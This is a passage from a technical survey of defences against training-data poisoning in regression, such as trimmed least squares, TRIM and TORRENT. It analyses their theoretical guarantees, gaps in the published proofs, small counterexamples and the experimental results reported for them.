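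In *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery*, Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025) gave what they believe is the first polynomial-time method with a guarantee for arbitrary clean and poisoned rows. The method may return a much larger subspace than the true one. If the true subspace has 10 dimensions out of 400, their theorem allows an answer with as many as 351, and a regression on 351 coordinates would lose most of the benefit of low rank.

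### When the features contain errors

When the data contain measurement errors, the clean rows lie only near the true subspace, and Liu and colleagues' theorem compares two residuals. One is the noise residual (NR), the square root of the sum of the clean rows' squared distances from the true subspace. Liu and colleagues assume that the true subspace is the one that fits the clean rows best.

The sub-matrix residual, SR, is the smallest residual that a wrong k-dimensional subspace can have on the clean rows that remain after any n₁ of them are deleted. An attacker can insert n₁ rows that lie exactly in that subspace, so its residual is SR, compared with NR for the true subspace. The theorem states that if SR > NR, the search finds the true subspace exactly, and that otherwise no algorithm does so with probability above one half.

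However, SR can never exceed NR if the features contain any error and the attacker may add even one row. The definition of SR counts a subspace as wrong even if it differs from the true one by a tiny angle, and a small enough tilt raises the residual by less than deleting the noisiest row lowers it.

With 50 clean rows at (1, 0.1) and 50 at (1, −0.1), the best line through the origin is the horizontal axis, and NR is √(100 × 0.01) = 1. If one row at (1, −0.1) is deleted, a line with slope 0.005 fits the other 99 rows with a residual of about 0.996. SR is therefore below NR, and one poisoned row is enough to make exact recovery impossible.

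A line that is wrong by 0.3 degrees would do little harm, so the defender needs a bound on the distance between the estimated subspace and the true one, which this theorem does not give. Xu and colleagues give an approximate guarantee for noisy data, with an error proportional to the size of the noise, if the ratio of poisoned to clean rows is at most 9/(1024μk). The general-position model does not extend easily to noisy data, according to *An Overview of Robust Subspace Recovery* (2018). A year later, Maunu and Lerman described the general noisy problem as largely open.

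### The bound on the prediction error

The second stage assumes that the first has found the right subspace. It fits the k coefficients by least trimmed squares, dropping n₁ rows. Liu and colleagues bound the expected squared difference between its predictions and those of the true coefficients by

4σ² · (1 + √(1/(1 − γ)))² · log h.

For any h above 1, the bound fails with probability at most c/h², where c is a constant. (The printed lemma has log c instead of log h, but the proof uses log h.) With γ = 0.1 and h = 100, the bound is about 78σ². An earlier version of the paper, *Robust High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2016), contains the same bound and proof.

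The proof starts by comparing the fitted coefficients with the true ones. The true coefficients leave only noise as the residual on the n clean rows. The fitted coefficients have the smallest trimmed sum, so their total squared residual on the kept rows is no larger than the total squared noise. At least n − n₁ of the kept rows are clean. On these clean rows, both the fitted model's residuals and the noise are small, so the fitted and true predictions must be close.

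One step of the proof assumes that a bound on the noise in a single row holds for all rows at once, which becomes false as the number of rows grows. This is easy to fix because the proof depends only on the total squared noise, which is close to nσ² in a large data set. The average squared difference on the surviving clean rows is then at most about 4σ²/(1 − γ).

The last step is harder to repair. Liu and colleagues let n grow and use the law of large numbers to replace the average over the surviving clean rows with the expectation over all clean data. The law applies to random samples, but the surviving rows aren't a random sample because the attacker influences which clean rows the regression trims. The fitted coefficients also depend on the surviving rows. The argument works only if every large subset of clean rows is representative of all the clean data, and neither the low-rank assumption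 nor anything in the appendix guarantees this.

A small example shows that the bound can fail. Suppose k = 1 and the true slope is 1. Ninety clean rows have x = 0.001, ten have x = 1, and the noise has standard deviation 0.1. No clean row is zero, so MS = 0. The attacker adds ten rows with x = 1 and y = −9. These rows lie in the correct subspace, so they do not disturb the first stage.

The regression must keep 100 of the 110 rows. With a slope of 1, it keeps the clean rows, and their squared residuals add up to about 100 × 0.01 = 1. With a slope of −9, it keeps the ten poisoned rows, which fit perfectly, and the 90 clean rows at x = 0.001. The wrong slope changes the predictions for those 90 rows by only 0.01, so the squared residuals add up to about 90 × 0.0101 = 0.91. The trimmed regression will therefore usually return a slope near −9.

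On the 90 surviving clean rows, the average squared difference between the fitted and true predictions is 0.0001, in line with the first part of the proof. Over all the clean data, the average is about 10, because the fitted predictions are off by 10 units on each of the ten trimmed rows. The lemma's bound for h = 100 is 0.78.

If the responses contain no noise, the attacker can do nothing when n₁ + MS < n, because the surviving clean rows then span the whole subspace, and a model that predicts them perfectly must predict every clean row perfectly. Liu and colleagues remark that this holds as long as γ is below 1, but the disease example contradicts them. If ten poisoned rows copy the features of the ten patients but reverse the sign of their responses, two opposite slopes each fit 100 rows perfectly.

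### The missing condition

Bhatia and colleagues named this kind of condition subset strong convexity and made it central to their own proof. It requires every subset of the rows above a given size to vary enough in every direction. They need it for every subset because their attacker can corrupt exactly those rows that are most damaging to lose.

Liu and colleagues' argument can include this condition as a number κ. Suppose that for every subset of n − n₁ clean rows, and in every direction within the subspace, the average squared coordinate is at least κ times its average over all the clean data. Then, in a large data set, the expected squared difference in predictions is at most about 4σ²/(κ(1 − γ)). In the example with slope −9, κ is about 0.00001, so the corrected bound is thousands of times larger than the original.

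For Gaussian features, κ is much better. If the attacker makes the regression lose the 10% of rows with the largest squared coordinates along some direction, the average squared coordinate of the remaining rows is still 62% of its original value. If it loses 50%, the figure is 14%. The condition is also easy to prove for Gaussian rows, by adding up the small probabilities that it fails on each subset, as *Robust Sparse Regression with Non-Isotropic Designs* (2024) notes for a related problem.

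Hypercontractivity is a weaker assumption that also works. If its constant for the fourth moment is C, any fraction γ of the rows accounts for at most √(Cγ) of the second moment. For a Gaussian, C = 3, so a tenth of the rows accounts for at most 55%. In the failed example, C = 10, so the bound rises to 100%, and a tenth of the rows does account for nearly all of the second moment.

The guarantee therefore needs a distributional assumption beyond low rank. This assumption is still milder than the one Chen and colleagues made, because it allows features to depend on one another and to have heavier tails than a Gaussian.

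### The experiments

Liu and colleagues first tested subspace recovery on simulated tables with 400 rows, 400 features and k = 10. The poisoned rows lay in a ten-dimensional subspace that shared five dimensions with the clean rows' subspace. They designed this attack to be as hard as possible for their algorithm. The algorithm identified every poisoned row when there were up to 190, and failed when there were 200.

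This agrees closely with the theory. The clean rows were Gaussian, so MS = 9 and recovery is possible with up to 195 poisoned rows out of 400. They also had no rare features, which made them the most favourable kind of clean data. Outlier Pursuit began to fail at 20 poisoned rows, although its theorem covers at most two in this setting.

They then added measurement errors with a variance of 0.01 and reported complete recovery of the low-rank table with fewer than 120 poisoned rows. Because they measured the average error in the recovered entries, this is evidence of close recovery, not of the exact recovery in the theorem.

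A separate test of the trimmed regression used 20 features and k = 20, so there was no lower-dimensional subspace to find. The regression's prediction error was nearly as low as that of ordinary least squares fitted to the clean rows alone, and far below that of Chen and colleagues' method.

The final test used 18,000 real records of web domains that computers in a large company had contacted in 2015. The company's logs provided 91 features, including the number of connections and the length of the web address, and Liu and colleagues added others, such as the age of the domain. The model predicted how likely each domain was to be malicious, on a scale from 0 to 1, and they counted scores above 0.5 as malicious. They trained the model on three months of data and tested it on a fourth month.

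They compared their trimmed method with ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared coefficients. Ridge regression's accuracy dropped sharply after about 4,000 poisoned rows. The trimmed method stayed almost perfectly accurate until there were more than 10,000, which they report as 55% of the data set.

If 10,000 of the 18,000 received rows were poisoned, the attacker controlled a majority, and no method can withstand every attack of that size. If the poisoned rows were added to 18,000 clean ones, the attacker's share was 36%, which is still very high. The result therefore probably depends a good deal on which attack was used.

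Liu and colleagues took that attack from *Is feature selection secure against training data poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015, posted online in 2018). It moves the poisoned rows step by step in the direction that changes the fitted model most. Xiao and colleagues designed it for the Lasso, ridge regression and the elastic net, which combines the Lasso and ridge penalties. With 20% poisoning, it raised the Lasso's classification error from 2% to 20%.

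None of those three methods discards rows, so the attack doesn't need to keep the residuals of the poisoned rows small. The threat model of Liu and colleagues allows the attacker to know about the trimming. Such an attacker would instead choose rows that the regression keeps, like the ten at x = 1, y = −9.

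## What do trimming methods guarantee, and where do they need a linear model?

The low-rank method of Liu and colleagues finds a subspace before it trims rows. TRIM, a defence by Jagielski and colleagues, trims the original rows without finding a subspace. Their theorem assumes nothing about the distribution of the clean data, but it is weaker than a recovery guarantee and applies to a fit that TRIM may not find.

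### How TRIM works

The defender receives N rows, of which n are clean and n₁ are poisoned, and has to know n. TRIM looks for the n rows that a linear model can fit best:

1. Choose n of the N rows at random and fit the model to them.
2. Compute the residual of every row, including the rows left out of the fit.
3. Keep the n rows with the smallest squared residuals.
4. Fit the model to those rows, and return to step 2 unless the loss has stayed the same.

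The model can be ordinary least squares, ridge regression, the Lasso or the elastic net. The loss is the mean squared error plus any penalty the model puts on the coefficients.

Jagielski and colleagues proved that TRIM stops after a finite number of rounds. Neither step 3 nor step 4 can raise the loss, because step 3 picks the best rows for the current coefficients and step 4 picks the best coefficients for the current rows. The loss falls in every round until the last, so TRIM never returns to a set of rows it has left. The number of rounds is therefore at most the number of ways to choose n rows out of N. For 80 rows out of 100 that is about 5 × 10²⁰, but in their experiments TRIM needed a few dozen rounds at most.

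### When TRIM stops at the wrong fit

TRIM can stop without having found the best rows. In the earlier example, there are nine clean rows at x = 1, y = 1 and one poisoned row at x = 10, y = −10. Nine times out of ten, the random start includes the poisoned row and eight clean ones, which gives a slope of (8 − 100)/(8 + 100), or −0.85. The poisoned row misses this line by 1.48 and each clean row misses it by 1.85, so TRIM keeps the poisoned row, drops a clean one, gets the same slope again and stops. A slope of 1 would fit the nine clean rows perfectly, but TRIM finds it only if the random start leaves out the poisoned row.

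This can still happen when inserted values must lie between 0 and 1 after scaling, as Jagielski and colleagues require. If the clean rows are at x = 0.1, y = 0.1 and the poisoned row is at x = 1, y = 0, TRIM returns a slope of 0.07 from nine out of ten starts.

Exact least trimmed squares would return the right slope in both examples, but it is hard to compute. *BSA* (2010) proves that every local minimum of the trimmed loss is an ordinary least-squares fit to some subset of the rows, so the number of candidates is finite but enormous. According to *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* (2009), the problem is equivalent to an NP-hard one, and exact computation takes exponentially many steps and suits only small data sets. More recently, *Computation of Least Trimmed Squares* (2026) develops a branch-and-bound search, which rules out whole groups of candidates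 at once.

A remedy that takes less computation is to run TRIM from many random starts and keep the fit with the lowest loss. In the ten-row example, 50 starts would have a 99.5% chance of including a good one. In larger data sets, a start with fewer rows is more likely to be free of poison, but it needs at least as many rows as there are coefficients. If the attacker controls 20% of the rows, ten random rows are all clean about 11% of the time. For 167 rows, one for each feature in the Warfarin data, the probability is below 10⁻¹⁶. TRIM can also recover from a start that contains some poison, but the convergence proof does not guarantee it.

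### What the error theorem bounds

The error theorem of Jagielski and colleagues concerns the global optimum, which is the best fit to the best n rows. Let α = n₁/n be the ratio of poisoned to clean rows, and suppose it is below 1. Then there is a set of (1 − α)n clean rows on which the global optimum has a mean squared error of at most

(1 + α/(1 − α)) · L,

where L is the loss of the model fitted to all n clean rows. The factor simplifies to 1/(1 − α).

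The proof is short. Without a penalty, the search for the best n rows could always choose the n clean ones, so the squared residuals on the rows it chooses add up to at most nL. At most n₁ of these rows are poisoned, so at least n − n₁ are clean. The squared residuals on the clean rows also add up to at most nL, and dividing by (1 − α)n gives the bound. With a penalty, the argument is much the same, but L includes the penalty, so the bound is looser.

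Jagielski and colleagues quote a factor of 1.25 for α = 0.2. But if the attacker controls 20% of the received rows, α is 0.25 and the factor is 1.33. The table shows how the guarantee weakens as the attacker's share grows.

| Corruption fraction (share of received rows) | α | Factor | Clean rows covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.13 | 89% |
| 20% | 0.25 | 1.33 | 75% |
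| 30% | 0.43 | 1.75 | 57% |
| 40% | 0.67 | 3.00 | 33% |

The bound holds for any clean data and any attack, but it does not cover the clean rows that trimming drops. In the example from the low-rank setting where the fitted slope was −9 instead of 1, trimming dropped the ten clean rows at x = 1. The mean squared error on the other 90 clean rows was 0.0101, within the theorem's limit of 0.0111, but over all 100 it was about 10.

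Jagielski and colleagues argue that if α is small enough, the error on the covered rows must be close to the error on all the clean data, for any coefficients and whichever rows the subset contains. The example shows that this is an extra assumption about the data, the same one missing from the low-rank guarantee.

Even on the covered rows, the theorem limits only the average squared error. Suppose the clean fit to 1,000 rows has a mean squared error of 0.1. The theorem then limits the squared residuals on the covered rows to a total of 100, which a single row could reach with an error of 10. With 100,000 rows and the same clean error, a single row could be wrong by 100. More data therefore weakens the theorem's limit on the error for any one patient in the training set, and the theorem gives no limit for a new patient.

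### Where TRIM needs a linear model

The proof of the error theorem relies only on having the best fit to the best subset, not on the model being linear, so it would work equally well for a decision tree or a neural network.

The algorithm does need linearity, because step 4 has to find the best coefficients for the rows it keeps. A linear model's squared error is a convex function of the coefficients, so it has no separate valleys, and a method that keeps moving downhill reaches the minimum. The penalties in ridge regression, the Lasso and the elastic net are also convex.

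A neural network's error is not convex in its weights, and training from different starting points can reach different weights. Even if TRIM kept exactly the clean rows, it might return a poor fit to them. The proof that TRIM stops also no longer holds, because it requires each set of rows to have a single loss. Training longer on the same rows can lower the loss, and restarting from random weights can lead to a higher one. *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018) alternates between fitting and trimming in the same way for general models, but it replaces the exact fit with stochastic gradient steps and runs for a number of rounds that the user chooses in advance.

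A very flexible model also makes the error theorem uninformative. If a network can fit all N received rows exactly, including the poisoned ones, then every set of n rows has zero loss, and the loss gives no basis for dropping the poisoned rows. The theorem correctly implies zero error on the covered clean rows, but the poisoned rows can change the network's predictions everywhere else.

### TORRENT and its condition on the rows

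Bhatia and colleagues had already analysed a similar algorithm, TORRENT, for attacks on the responses. It alternates between fitting and trimming as TRIM does, but it starts by fitting all the rows, and the user chooses the share β of rows to drop. β must be at least the share of corrupted responses. Their theorem bounds the coefficient error of the fit that the algorithm actually returns. But it assumes that the clean responses follow a linear rule and that every large subset of the rows is well conditioned. The second assumption is the condition missing from the low-rank guarantee.

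With one feature, the condition is that the sum of x² over the share β of rows where x² is largest must be less than 0.41 times the sum over the remaining rows. With several features, after a suitable linear change of features, the largest such sum across all directions must be less than 0.41 times the smallest remaining sum across all directions.

This condition makes the corruption shrink from round to round. Corrupted responses among the kept rows shift the coefficients, but only slightly if those rows have modest feature values and the kept rows as a whole vary enough. The clean rows then have small residuals, so any corrupted response that survives the next trimming must also have a small residual, and therefore a small corruption. If q is the ratio of the two totals, the surviving corruption (the square root of its sum of squares) after each round is at most 2.41q times what it was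 before. Since q is below 0.41, this multiplier is below 1, and without noise the coefficients converge to the true ones.

If 100 rows all have x = 1 and β is 0.2, then q = 20/80 = 0.25, and each round leaves at most 60% of the corruption. The condition holds for these rows as long as β is below 29%. It is harder to meet with Gaussian features, because the rows with the largest values account for a disproportionate share of the total. For one Gaussian feature and unlimited data, the condition fails at a β of about 5%. Bhatia and colleagues prove a lower limit of 1/65 for Gaussian features because their proof uses cautious estimates.

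In the ten-row example, x² is 100 for the poisoned row and adds up to 9 over the rest, so the condition fails badly. The theorem applies to any received features that satisfy the condition, even if the attacker chose some of them. A defender can check a stricter version using leverages. If the βn largest leverages add up to less than 0.29, the condition holds. But all the leverages add up to the number of coefficients, so with ten coefficients this check always fails for a β above 2.9%. Even when the check succeeds, the defender still has to assume that the clean responses follow a linear model.

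Noise weakens the guarantee. For noisy responses, the theorem of Bhatia and colleagues requires q to be below 1/16. Its bound on the coefficient error is proportional to the typical size of the noise, and does not shrink towards zero as the data set grows or the attacker's share falls.

TORRENT relies on linearity more than TRIM's error theorem does. Least-squares coefficients are a linear function of the responses, so the fitted coefficients equal the true ones plus a separate term caused by the corruption. The proof tracks that term from one round to the next, using a formula that neural networks don't have.

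In simulations with random corruptions, Bhatia and colleagues found that TORRENT became more accurate as the corruptions grew larger, because large errors are easier to identify. A version for sparse regression recovered the coefficients even with 70% of the responses corrupted. That is above the 50% limit for worst-case attacks, so success against random errors is weak evidence that a method can withstand worst-case attacks.

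### The 2018 experiments

Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM on three real data sets covering Warfarin doses, interest rates on Lending Club loans, and house sale prices. After they converted categories into numerical columns, the data sets had 167, 89 and 275 features. They took 1,400 records from each, used a third for training, and added poisoned rows that made up 4% to 20% of the training data.

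Without a defence, the attacks raised the mean squared error by a factor of up to 156, and by a factor of 60 for ridge regression on house prices. Some older defences increased the error further. In the ridge tests, Huber's method multiplied the undefended error by 3.3. RANSAC, which fits many random samples and looks for a model with few outliers, reduced the error but left it 4.7 times as high as without poisoning.

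TRIM's error was never more than 1% above the unpoisoned model's, far below the 33% that the theorem allows at the highest poisoning rate. For the Lasso on house prices, TRIM's error was 6% lower than the unpoisoned model's, perhaps because trimming also removed some unusual houses. TRIM took 0.02 seconds on the house data, compared with 7.9 seconds for Huber's method.

Jagielski and colleagues also tested the trimmed inner product method of Chen and colleagues, and in the worst case its error was 63,087 times that of the undefended model. They attribute this to the method's assumption that features are independent, which none of the three data sets satisfied.

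TRIM had two advantages in these tests. It received the number of poisoned rows, which a real defender would have to guess. As in the tests of the low-rank method, the attack was also designed for regressions that keep every row.

### The tests of January 2026

In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that give up some damage to be harder to detect. Their attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence. They used data on loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances, with 253 to 9,868 training rows. They varied the poisoned share from 0% to 45% and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

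They measured each defence by its gain, the percentage by which it lowers the test error compared with no defence. A defence that raises the error from 0.5 to 0.6 has a gain of −20%.

The first round of tests covered TRIM, Huber's method and SEVER, which removes rows whose gradients stand out in the direction where the gradients vary most. Even against attacks that were not designed to avoid detection, some of these defences helped only when the poisoned share was below about 15%, and did harm above that. Huber's method did poorly on every data set except appliances. When the attacks were weighted mostly towards avoiding detection, most of the defences did harm.

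A second round added two more defences, Proda and DUTI. Proda fits models to many small groups of rows, refits each one to the rows with the lowest errors, and keeps the best result. Much like TRIM and SEVER, it did well when a small share of the rows was poisoned and worse when the share was larger. DUTI, which relies on a small set of rows known to be clean, generally did well but did poorly on the Boston data.

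Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used a 40% rejection rate for every defence that needs one, whatever the true share of poisoned rows. This handicaps TRIM when there is little poison. If the attacker controls 10% of the rows and TRIM drops exactly that share, its theorem covers 89% of the clean rows. If TRIM drops 40%, the same argument covers only 56%. If 45% of the rows are poisoned, dropping 40% is certain to leave some of them in.

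TRIM can miss poisoned rows even when the rejection rate is correct. In a simulated example with one feature, they told TRIM the exact number of poisoned rows, and it still began to miss some at a poisoned share of about 24%. They suggest that the poisoned rows pull the line so close that the clean rows' residuals are at least as large as the poisoned rows'. The same thing happens in the ten-row example. They leave a fuller test of this explanation to future work.

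They also attacked small neural networks with two hidden layers, using the loan and heart disease data. Most defences again failed against the stealthier attacks, and on the loan data they generally did worse than with linear regression.

The BayesClean defence fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each row a predicted response and a standard deviation. It rejects rows whose responses are too many standard deviations from the prediction. Poisoned rows that are inconsistent with the clean ones increase the estimated noise, so the accepted range widens as poisoning increases. The defender does not have to guess how many rows are poisoned.

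BayesClean was competitive with the other defences when little of the data was poisoned, and better than most of them when the poisoned share was above roughly 20% to 30%, even against stealthy attacks. But in the experiments, it kept only rows within half a standard deviation of the prediction. With Gaussian residuals and no attack, that rule would discard about 62% of the clean rows.

The printed formula also differs from the description. It compares the absolute value of the response with the absolute value of the sum of the prediction and half a standard deviation. If the prediction is −2 and the standard deviation is 1, this would reject a response of exactly −2, so the formula is probably a misprint. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues do not prove a bound on the harm an attacker can do to BayesClean, and they did not test it against an attacker who knew the rejection rule.

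## What is left of a guarantee when its assumptions are false?

Every recovery guarantee described so far depends on a condition that the clean data may not meet. Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that if the condition is false, there is "no guarantee at all". They add that such conditions rarely hold in practice and are hard to verify.

In their introduction, Hammoudeh and Lowd mistakenly cite the 2017 paper by Liu and colleagues as a method that assumes sparsity. That paper assumes low-rank features, as Hammoudeh and Lowd correctly write in their section on related work.

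They also list the paper by Klivans and colleagues twice, once among guarantees that need strong distributional assumptions and once among those that need none. The main theorem belongs in the first group because it requires the features to be hypercontractive. A second theorem bounds the absolute rather than the squared error and does not require hypercontractivity, which may explain the second listing. The first listing also describes the guarantee as pointwise, but Klivans and colleagues bound an average over the whole distribution. A bound on the coefficient error is closer to pointwise, since the error in any one prediction is at most the coefficient error times the norm of the feature vector.

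A theorem of the form "if A, then B" implies nothing about B when A is false. But many of these theorems cover a range of conditions, one for each value of some constant. If the true constant is larger than the user supposed, the theorem may still apply, with a weaker bound.

### A method that fails without its assumption

The charge fits the 2013 method of Chen and colleagues well. The method's guarantee assumes independent features and has no constant that measures how far the features are from independent. The three-feature example showed that correlation alone can break the method.

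Liu and colleagues tested a version of this method on simulated data with 20 features, all of them relevant, and 400 rows, of which 10 to 200 were poisoned. Its prediction error was orders of magnitude larger than the other methods' errors, so they left it out of their graph. The other methods included ordinary least squares fitted to all the rows, with no defence against the poisoned ones.

Liu and colleagues called the result surprising and did not explain it, but the way they generated the features suggests a reason. They multiplied two matrices of independent Gaussian numbers, so each feature is a different weighted sum of the same 20 hidden values. Two such features typically have a correlation of about 0.2, positive or negative.

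Even a correlation of 0.2 matters, because each of the method's coefficients picks up a contribution from all 19 other features. With unlimited data and no attacker, the method would return the covariance matrix times the true coefficients. For features of this kind, rescaled to variance 1, and true coefficients in a random direction, the mean squared error would be about twice the variance of the true predictions, which is worse than always predicting zero.

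The scale of the features may also have increased the error, because their variance was about 20 before any rescaling and the method treats it as 1. Without rescaling, a typical error would be about 45 times the size of a typical true prediction. Both explanations are inferences from the set-up, and repeating the test with independent features of variance 1 would check them.

### Why recovery needs some condition on the data

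Trimmed regression did well on the same simulated data, so a better method can work without independence. Every method still needs some conditions, which Klivans and colleagues prove with two clean distributions that an attacker can make indistinguishable.

Each row in both distributions starts from a hidden number α, drawn evenly from between −1 and 1, and the response equals α. In 99% of the rows, both features equal α as well. The two distributions differ only in the remaining 1%:

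- In the first, the rare rows have features (10α, α). The response always equals the second feature, so the true coefficients are (0, 1).
- In the second, the rare rows have features (α, 10α). The response always equals the first feature, so the true coefficients are (1, 0).

Suppose the clean data contain 10,000 rows, about 100 of them rare. The attacker picks half of the rare rows and swaps the two feature values in each. Whichever distribution the clean data came from, the defender receives about 9,900 ordinary rows and about 50 rare rows of each kind. The attacker has changed only about 0.5% of the rows, yet no learner can tell which coefficients are right, even with unlimited data and computing time.

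A learner can compromise by giving both features similar weights, but it is then wrong on the rare rows under either distribution. The best compromise, a weight of about 0.4 on each, has a mean squared error of 0.052 under both. For comparison, always predicting zero has an error of 0.33, and the right coefficients have an error of zero.

This unavoidable error does not shrink with the attacker's budget, because Klivans and colleagues make the features in the rare rows larger as those rows become rarer. If only 0.01% of the rows are rare and the multiplier is 100 instead of 10, the best compromise has an error of 0.065. Ordinary least squares on the clean data would find the exact coefficients in each case. Limiting the size of the responses would not help either, since they already lie between −1 and 1.

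### What a moment condition rules out

The attack works because very few rows carry any information about the difference between the two features. The 100-row example that broke the low-rank guarantee had a similar weakness. Hypercontractivity excludes such data by limiting the ratio of the fourth moment to the square of the second moment.

The simplest case is a feature x that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so x² and x⁴ both average p, and the ratio of the average of x⁴ to the square of the average of x² is p/p² = 1/p. If the feature is present in 5% of the rows, the ratio is 20, compared with 3 for a Gaussian.

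The condition has to cover every direction, because checking each feature separately can miss the problem. In the first distribution above, the two features have ratios of 46 and 1.8, but their difference has a ratio of 180.

If the ratio is at most K in every direction, then in each direction where the features vary, at least 1/K of the clean rows are non-zero. For K = 20, that is 5% of the clean rows. An attacker with a small enough budget cannot outnumber them.

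For the feature that equals 0 or 1, this argument gives the exact limit when there is no noise. An attacker who replaces half of the rows with x = 1, a share p/2 of all rows, can make two slopes fit equally well. If the attacker replaces fewer rows, the wrong slope always fits fewer rows than the right one, so the defender can find the right one by counting the rows each slope fits. Recovery is possible if the corruption fraction ε is below p/2 = 1/(2K), which is 2.5% when p is 5%, and impossible otherwise.

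The same search works for any noise-free linear data with enough rows, as long as ε is below 1/(2K). For many distributions, this limit is far lower than necessary. A Gaussian has K = 3, which gives a limit of 17%, but the true limit is 50% because almost no Gaussian row is exactly zero in any given direction.

With noise, the guarantee weakens gradually as K grows. Klivans and colleagues prove that a fit with low loss on most of the received rows must also have fairly low error on clean data. The table shows a rough upper limit on the expected squared error for new clean data, calculated from the constants in their proof. The calculation assumes Gaussian noise with variance 1, an attacker who replaces 0.1% of the rows, and a defender who searches exhaustively for the best fit. The best possible expected squared error is 1.

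| Ratio K | Limit on the expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 68 |
| 125 or more | none |

A user who assumed Gaussian features when the true ratio was 20 would still have a guarantee, but it would be about 2.6 times weaker than expected. If the true ratio was 125, there would be no guarantee. The actual errors may be much lower than the guarantee allows, because the proof uses conservative estimates.

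The theorem on absolute error instead weakens as the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix grows. Suppose the responses have no noise, and a fit is perfect on 99% of the clean rows, with coefficients no larger overall than the true ones. If the eigenvalues are all equal, the average absolute error is at most 20% of the typical (root-mean-square) response. In the earlier example with three correlated features, the limit is 70%. This guarantee needs no moment condition, but it must allow some error even without noise, because the two distributions discussed earlier are indistinguishable.

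### When the clean relationship is not linear

Suppose 100 unpoisoned rows all have x = 1, and 90 of them have y = 1 while the other ten have y = −1. The ten might represent patients who react to a drug in the opposite way from everyone else. Least squares gives a slope of 0.8 and a mean squared error of 0.36.

If the defender sets TRIM to drop 10% of the rows, it deletes exactly those ten patients and returns a slope of 1. There was no attacker, so the defence alone raises the mean squared error over all 100 patients to 0.40 and the error in predictions for the minority from 1.8 to 2.

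An attacker could get the same result by adding ten more rows at x = 1, y = 1. These would not look suspicious, because they agree with the majority. The defender then keeps the best-fitting 100 of the 110 rows, which are the 90 clean rows of the majority and the ten new ones. The error theorem of Jagielski and colleagues still holds, because it covers only 90 of the clean rows and the model fits those perfectly.

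A recovery guarantee can still hold here if the user wants the majority's slope. The proof does not depend on who produced the rows that break the linear rule, so we can count the honest minority as corrupted. A method that tolerates 15% corruption still recovers the majority's slope when 10% of the honest rows break the rule and an attacker replaces another 5%. The same reasoning applies to any distributional assumption that fails on only a small share of the rows. It does not help when every row departs slightly from the assumption, as with a gently curved relationship.

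The guarantee of Klivans and colleagues allows for curves, but it ensures only that the error is close to that of the best linear function. In the patient example, that function has a slope of 0.8 and is wrong by 1.8 for each of the ten patients, so the guarantee is of little use to them.

An analyst who knows which patients belong to the minority can make the relationship linear again by adding a second feature that equals x for the minority and zero for everyone else, with a coefficient of −2. But this feature is non-zero in only 10% of the rows, so its moment ratio is 10. By the earlier calculation, an attacker who replaces 5% of the rows can hide its coefficient. The richer model satisfies the linearity assumption but needs a weaker moment condition, so it tolerates less poisoning.

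### Can a defender check the assumptions on poisoned data?

Even on clean data, hypercontractivity is hard to check when there are many features, because it has to hold in every direction. *Robust Regression Revisited* (2021) reports evidence that no efficient algorithm can certify a limit on the fourth-moment ratio in general. Klivans and colleagues assume a stronger property, certifiable hypercontractivity, which means that the limit has a proof of a particular algebraic form that a computer can search for efficiently.

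A more basic problem is that the attacker can remove the evidence that the moment condition is false. If the attacker in the 10,000-row example replaces all 100 rare rows with ordinary ones, the two features are equal in every row, and the moment ratio is 1.8 in every direction in which they vary. The received data would pass any test of the moment condition, although the clean data have a ratio of 180. A learner that gave each feature a weight of 0.5 would fit the received data perfectly but have a mean squared error of 0.07 on new clean data.

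The attacker can also make good data fail the test. In a sample of 1,000 rows with one Gaussian feature of variance 1, replacing a single row with one at x = 20 raises the ratio from about 3 to about 83.

A defender can test conditions on the received rows, such as the one Bhatia and colleagues use for TORRENT, but cannot confirm a condition on clean rows that may be missing. This limits what any test can achieve when the attacker can alter features.

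Since 2022, researchers have developed tests for the easier case in which the attacker can corrupt only the labels. *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (2022) proposed pairing each learner with a tester. The tester must accept with high probability if the assumption is true, and whenever it accepts, the learner's error must be close to the best possible. If the assumption is that the features are Gaussian, for instance, the tester only has to establish that they are close enough to Gaussian for the learner to work.

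*A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022) builds such a tester by comparing moments. The tester computes averages of low powers and products of the features, and checks that they are close to their values under the assumed distribution. If they are, the learner fits a polynomial to the labels. The tester runs on the true features, so an attacker cannot hide rare rows from it.

*Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms* (Goel, 2025) extended the idea to assumptions about how the labels were corrupted. When the test accepts, the learner also supplies a certificate that its classifier is close to optimal. An efficient algorithm exists for linear classifiers with Gaussian features if each label flips with a probability below one half, even if that probability depends on the features.

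But testing can be much harder than learning. If every label flips with probability one half, the labels are completely random and all classifiers are equally good, so learning is trivial. Testing still takes more than polynomial time, because the tester has to rule out a hidden pattern in labels that look random.

When the attacker can also alter features, a useful tester has to accept data that contain some bad rows. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) studies "tolerant" testers, which must accept data even if they are only close to the assumed distribution. Its algorithm looks for polynomials whose average over the received rows is larger than the assumed distribution allows, then deletes the rows where those polynomials are largest. It sets the cut-off so that it deletes few clean rows.

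They still have to specify a distribution in advance. They describe distributional assumptions as unavoidable because there is strong evidence that, without any, even linear classifiers are computationally hard to learn from noisy data. The obstacle is worse for regression, where even unlimited computing time does not remove it, because the two problems measure error differently. A classifier that is wrong on 1% of the rows has an error rate of 1%, but a regression's squared error on those rows can be as large as the feature values allow.

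*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) takes another approach, which assumes that the defender knows the distribution of the features. For each candidate classifier, the algorithm computes a lower bound on the share of rows that an attacker must have changed if that candidate were the true one. It then uses these bounds to choose a randomised classifier whose error is close to the share of rows the attacker changed, but there is no limit on its running time.

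This work also concerns classification, but the counting idea applies easily to the ten-row example. A true slope of 1 would require one changed row, and a true slope of −1 would require nine.

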